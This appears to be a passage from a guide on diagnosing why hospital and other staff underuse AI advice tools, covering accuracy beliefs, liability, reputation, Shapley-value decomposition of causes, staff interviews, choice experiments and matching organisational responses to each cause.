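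Beliefs about accuracy are the most likely confound when testing how people respond to advice labelled as AI or human. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, gave people identical advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a group of other people, and told everyone it was 80% accurate. In three tasks, such as identifying the period of a painting, most participants thought AI would do better than the average person, and they acted on the advice more often when it was labelled as AI. In the fourth task, spotting sarcasm, 80% thought humans were better, and participants acted more often on the advice labelled as human. Participants who changed their answer behaved much the same under either label.

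A label effect doesn't measure doubts about legitimacy, even when everyone has read the same accuracy figure, because people may still believe the specialist is more accurate. The Danish experiment with the dipstick and the AI tool has the same limitation. A hospital can reduce the problem by first asking staff how many of the next 20 disagreements they think the tool will get right, and how many the specialist will. If they give the same number for both and still follow the specialist more, beliefs about accuracy probably don't explain the difference.

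Almog's experiment is a good model for testing the effect of reputation, because the freelancers had the same tool, task and pay, and differed only in what the evaluator would see. Comparisons this clean are rare outside experiments. For example, Almog cites research in which judges changed how they used an algorithm's recommendations when public scrutiny increased, but the scrutiny came with an approaching election, which also changed their incentives.

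Liability cover is the hardest change to interpret. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) randomly assigned 96 physicians to one of four descriptions of who was responsible for a diagnosis. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from ChatGPT, and could then revise their diagnoses.

| What physicians read about responsibility | Final diagnoses correct | Average gap between confidence and correctness (0 to 1) |
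|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| The physician and the AI's developers share it equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Responsibility depends on the case, with a reminder when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Sharing responsibility equally and giving reminders both made physicians agree with the AI and revise their diagnoses more often, by similar amounts. But physicians with reminders became more accurate, while those who shared responsibility equally became overconfident or underconfident more often. The second group may also have become less accurate, though that drop could be due to chance. A hospital that measured only how often physicians followed the AI would have judged both approaches successful. Each group had only 24 physicians, and none of them faced a real lawsuit, so the exact figures deserve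 little weight. Still, this is a good reason to check whether staff covered by a liability promise continue to catch the tool's errors.

### A worked example with two causes

Suppose the hospital in the example suspects that its radiologists both underestimate the tool and dislike taking advice from AI. It collects past scans on which the tool and a senior specialist independently made the same recommendation, so it can truthfully attribute the recommendation to either. Each radiologist gives a diagnosis and then sees a recommendation that contradicts it. Some also see a record of how often such recommendations were right. The benchmark for these scans is again 70%.

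| Recommendations followed | No record | Record shown | Effect of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the AI | 30% | 45% | +15 |
| From the specialist | 50% | 55% | +5 |
| Effect of the specialist's name | +20 | +10 | |

The gap between the AI without a record (30%) and the specialist with one (55%) is 25 points. This comparison alone doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the missing record and how much to the AI label.

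If the hospital starts from 30% and adds the record first, the rate rises by 15 points to 45%, and changing the label adds the other 10. If it changes the label first, the label adds 20 points and the record only 5. Both calculations are correct. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes the same problem in bank forecasts, where analysts replace inputs one at a time and the share they assign to each depends on the order they choose.

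The order of the changes matters because the record and the specialist's name have partly the same effect. A radiologist who sees a respected colleague's name already assumes the advice is good, so the record adds less. Separately, the two changes account for 15 and 20 points, or 35 in total, but together they account for only 25. The other 10 are an overlap that can't be assigned to either cause alone. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) compares such joint effects to instant coffee, which requires both powder and water, so it would be arbitrary to credit all the pleasure of drinking it to whichever was added last. The record and the name differ from powder and water because each can partly replace the other, but dividing the credit is a problem in both cases.

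A common solution is to average over the possible orders:

record = ½ × [(45 − 30) + (55 − 50)] = ½ × (15 + 5) = 10 points

label = ½ × [(50 − 30) + (55 − 45)] = ½ × (20 + 10) = 15 points

These are Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing what a group achieves among its members. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) uses the same two-factor formula to work out why a lender's model turned someone down. The formula splits the overlap equally between the causes, as *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) explains for the general case. Here the overlap is 10 points, so subtracting 5 from each cause leaves 15 − 5 = 10 for the record and 20 − 5 = 15 for the label.

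The averages are a fair summary, but they are the wrong basis for deciding what to do. The hospital can't turn its software into a senior specialist, but it can show the software's record. Showing the record adds 15 points for AI advice, compared with 10 on average.

In the table, showing the record cut the specialist label's advantage from 20 points to 10, so about half of the advantage apparently came from a belief about accuracy that evidence could change. The remaining 10 points might come from doubts about the AI's legitimacy, disbelief in its record, or a feeling that it looks better to defer to a senior colleague than to software. The hospital would need the other tests to tell these apart.

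The last 15 points, from 55% to the benchmark of 70%, arise because the radiologists were too reluctant to take advice from anyone, even a senior specialist whose record they had seen. A campaign to build trust in AI would probably not narrow this part of the gap.

### Asking people for their reasons

The simplest test is to ask staff why they ignore the tool, but their answers are weak evidence. People sometimes don't know their reasons or invent them afterwards, and they may find some reasons safer to give than others. A doctor may find it easier to tell her manager that the tool makes mistakes than to admit she is afraid of looking incompetent.

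Written reasons have the same problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, which would at least make disagreements visible. But it also cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Doctors who know that a lawyer may read their notes will write them with that in mind.

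Staff give more useful answers when the person asking doesn't manage them and starts with open questions. Huang and colleagues had physicians describe in their own words what they had considered, and only then showed them seven statements to agree or disagree with, so that the statements couldn't suggest the answers. A radiologist who brings up lawsuits unprompted gives stronger evidence of concern about liability than one who ticks a box marked "liability".

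Yu and Talwalkar offer a one-page sheet for the follow-up questions, with four topics: the professional's background, her view of the AI, the consequences for her, and the implications for other people. They haven't tested how well it works, but it covers reputation and liability, which a questionnaire about trust would probably miss.

The interviewer should then ask what accuracy, on cases like hers, would change her mind. Suppose the tool is right in 80% of disagreements over routine scans:

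- If she says 70%, she has probably underestimated the tool, and the record should persuade her. If she sees it and still ignores the tool, accuracy wasn't her main objection.
- If she says 95%, she may have a good reason, such as the harm a false alarm does to her patients. The interviewer should ask whether she expects 95% from a colleague.
- If she says that no accuracy would be enough, she may object on principle. People who say this often turn out to be more flexible, so the next question is what else would have to change.

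People's stated reasons sometimes match their behaviour. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026), participants chose between imaginary medical visits and explained their choices. They most often mentioned the AI's performance (25.7%) and the presence of a clinician (22.7%), which also had the largest effects on what they chose. However, they had just read a list of the visits' features, and they had no reputation to protect.

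### Choice experiments

Bracic and colleagues got their main results from a choice experiment, the method that Wang and colleagues used with job seekers. Such an experiment can show, without asking people directly, how much accuracy they would give up for oversight.

In the medical version, 3,000 US adults imagined that they had a rash and that AI would make the initial diagnosis from a photograph. They then chose one visit from each of six pairs.

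| Feature of the visit | Change in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI about as good as a general practitioner, instead of worse | +19.1 |
| AI about as good as a specialist, instead of worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI better than a specialist, instead of worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| A clinician is present | +18.4 |
| The US Food and Drug Administration has approved the AI | +11.1 |
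| The Mayo Clinic, a well-known medical centre, has certified it | +11.1 |
| The local hospital has certified it | +7.8 |

A clinician's presence mattered about as much as raising a poor AI to the level of a general practitioner. Improving the AI from that level to better than a specialist added 13.4 points (32.5 − 19.1), less than the clinician's presence did. On these averages, a clinic that removed the clinician to pay for that upgrade would have made its visits less attractive.

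These figures are averages across all levels of performance, so they still don't show whether people wanted the clinician for reassurance or to catch the AI's mistakes. An organisation that runs its own choice experiment should check whether the value people place on oversight changes with the AI's accuracy, as Wang and colleagues did for appeals.

An organisation could ask its staff to make similar choices between tools that differ in their error rate, whether managers can see who followed the advice, who is liable, and whether patients can ask for a review. Because the choices would be hypothetical and staff would give up nothing by choosing more safeguards, the results would be better for ranking staff's concerns than for predicting how often they would use a tool.

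Without a choice experiment, an organisation cannot infer consent from continued use, because people who need a job will put up with a system they think is improper. Job seekers in Wang and colleagues' study rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring at 3.24 out of 5, but the legitimacy of such hiring at only 2.85.

### Matching the response to the cause

If the tool is inaccurate, the organisation should repair it or restrict it to the cases it handles well. The hospital in the example could switch its tool off for patients who have had surgery, so that radiologists don't have to remember the exception. If overrides show that staff have useful information the tool lacks, the hospital should protect their freedom to overrule it and, if it can, add the missing facts to the tool's inputs.

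**If staff underestimate the tool**, they need information. A local record of the tool's performance, broken down by type of case, is more useful than the supplier's overall figure. Staff should also learn how past disagreements with the tool turned out. Information may also help with legal fears, since the findings of Tacconelli and colleagues suggest that some doctors may be more afraid than necessary of following unusual AI advice. A hospital should have its own lawyers check this before it reassures anyone.

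**If staff doubt that the tool should influence the decision**, the organisation should consider changing how it governs the tool, because better accuracy figures don't address that doubt. It could let patients or applicants ask for a review, give them reasons they can dispute, and involve them in deciding what the tool predicts. A human reviewer isn't automatically a safeguard, though. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* argues that agencies should presume oversight ineffective until they have evidence that it works. The organisation would therefore need to check how many of the tool's mistakes its reviewers catch.

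**If staff are protecting themselves**, the organisation should change their incentives. It can stop showing managers how often each person switches, and write down who is responsible when someone follows or overrules the tool in good faith. Liu and Wu's results suggest reminding doctors of their own responsibility at the moment they disagree with the tool.

**If staff discount advice from everyone**, none of these measures targets the problem. Practice with feedback may help, since it lets staff compare their own record with their advisers'. The organisation could also give some types of case entirely to the tool or entirely to staff, but decisions the tool makes alone are automated decisions and need their own safeguards.

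Sometimes the right response is not to deploy the tool. This is clearest when the tool doesn't improve decisions even if staff use it as well as they can. It is also right when the people affected have a reasonable objection that no available safeguard resolves, such as a defendant's complaint that he can't contest an unexplained score. And if mistakes could be serious and the organisation can't find out how often they happen, its staff have good reason to be wary.

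### What small organisations cannot measure

The worked example needs a lot of data. With 100 disagreements in each of the four conditions, the 15-point effect of the record on AI advice would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The 10-point overlap would have a margin of about 19 points, so the hospital couldn't tell whether the overlap existed. To bring that margin down to 10 points, it would need about 370 disagreements per condition, or nearly 1,500 in all. If the tool and the radiologists disagree on a quarter of scans, that means almost 6,000 scans. The hospital would need even more if only a few radiologists read them, because each person's habits would influence many of the results.

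Each extra change doubles the number of conditions, so testing all five in every combination would take 32. A small clinic can't do this. It also can't measure rare harms. Even the Kenyan trial, with over 9,000 patients, was too small to rule them out. In a practice with five doctors, everyone can guess whose figures are whose, so it is hard to keep anyone's use of the tool private. Doctors who have seen the record will also soon tell the others about it.

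A small organisation can still run the tool silently for a few months and review every disagreement. Thirty or forty disagreements won't give a precise accuracy figure, but they may reveal an obvious weakness, such as recommending drugs the clinic can't get. The organisation can also hold the interviews, which need few resources, and pool its disagreements with those of similar clinics that use the same version of the tool. If it can test only one change, it should usually show staff the pooled record, because they need that information whatever the cause of their distrust.
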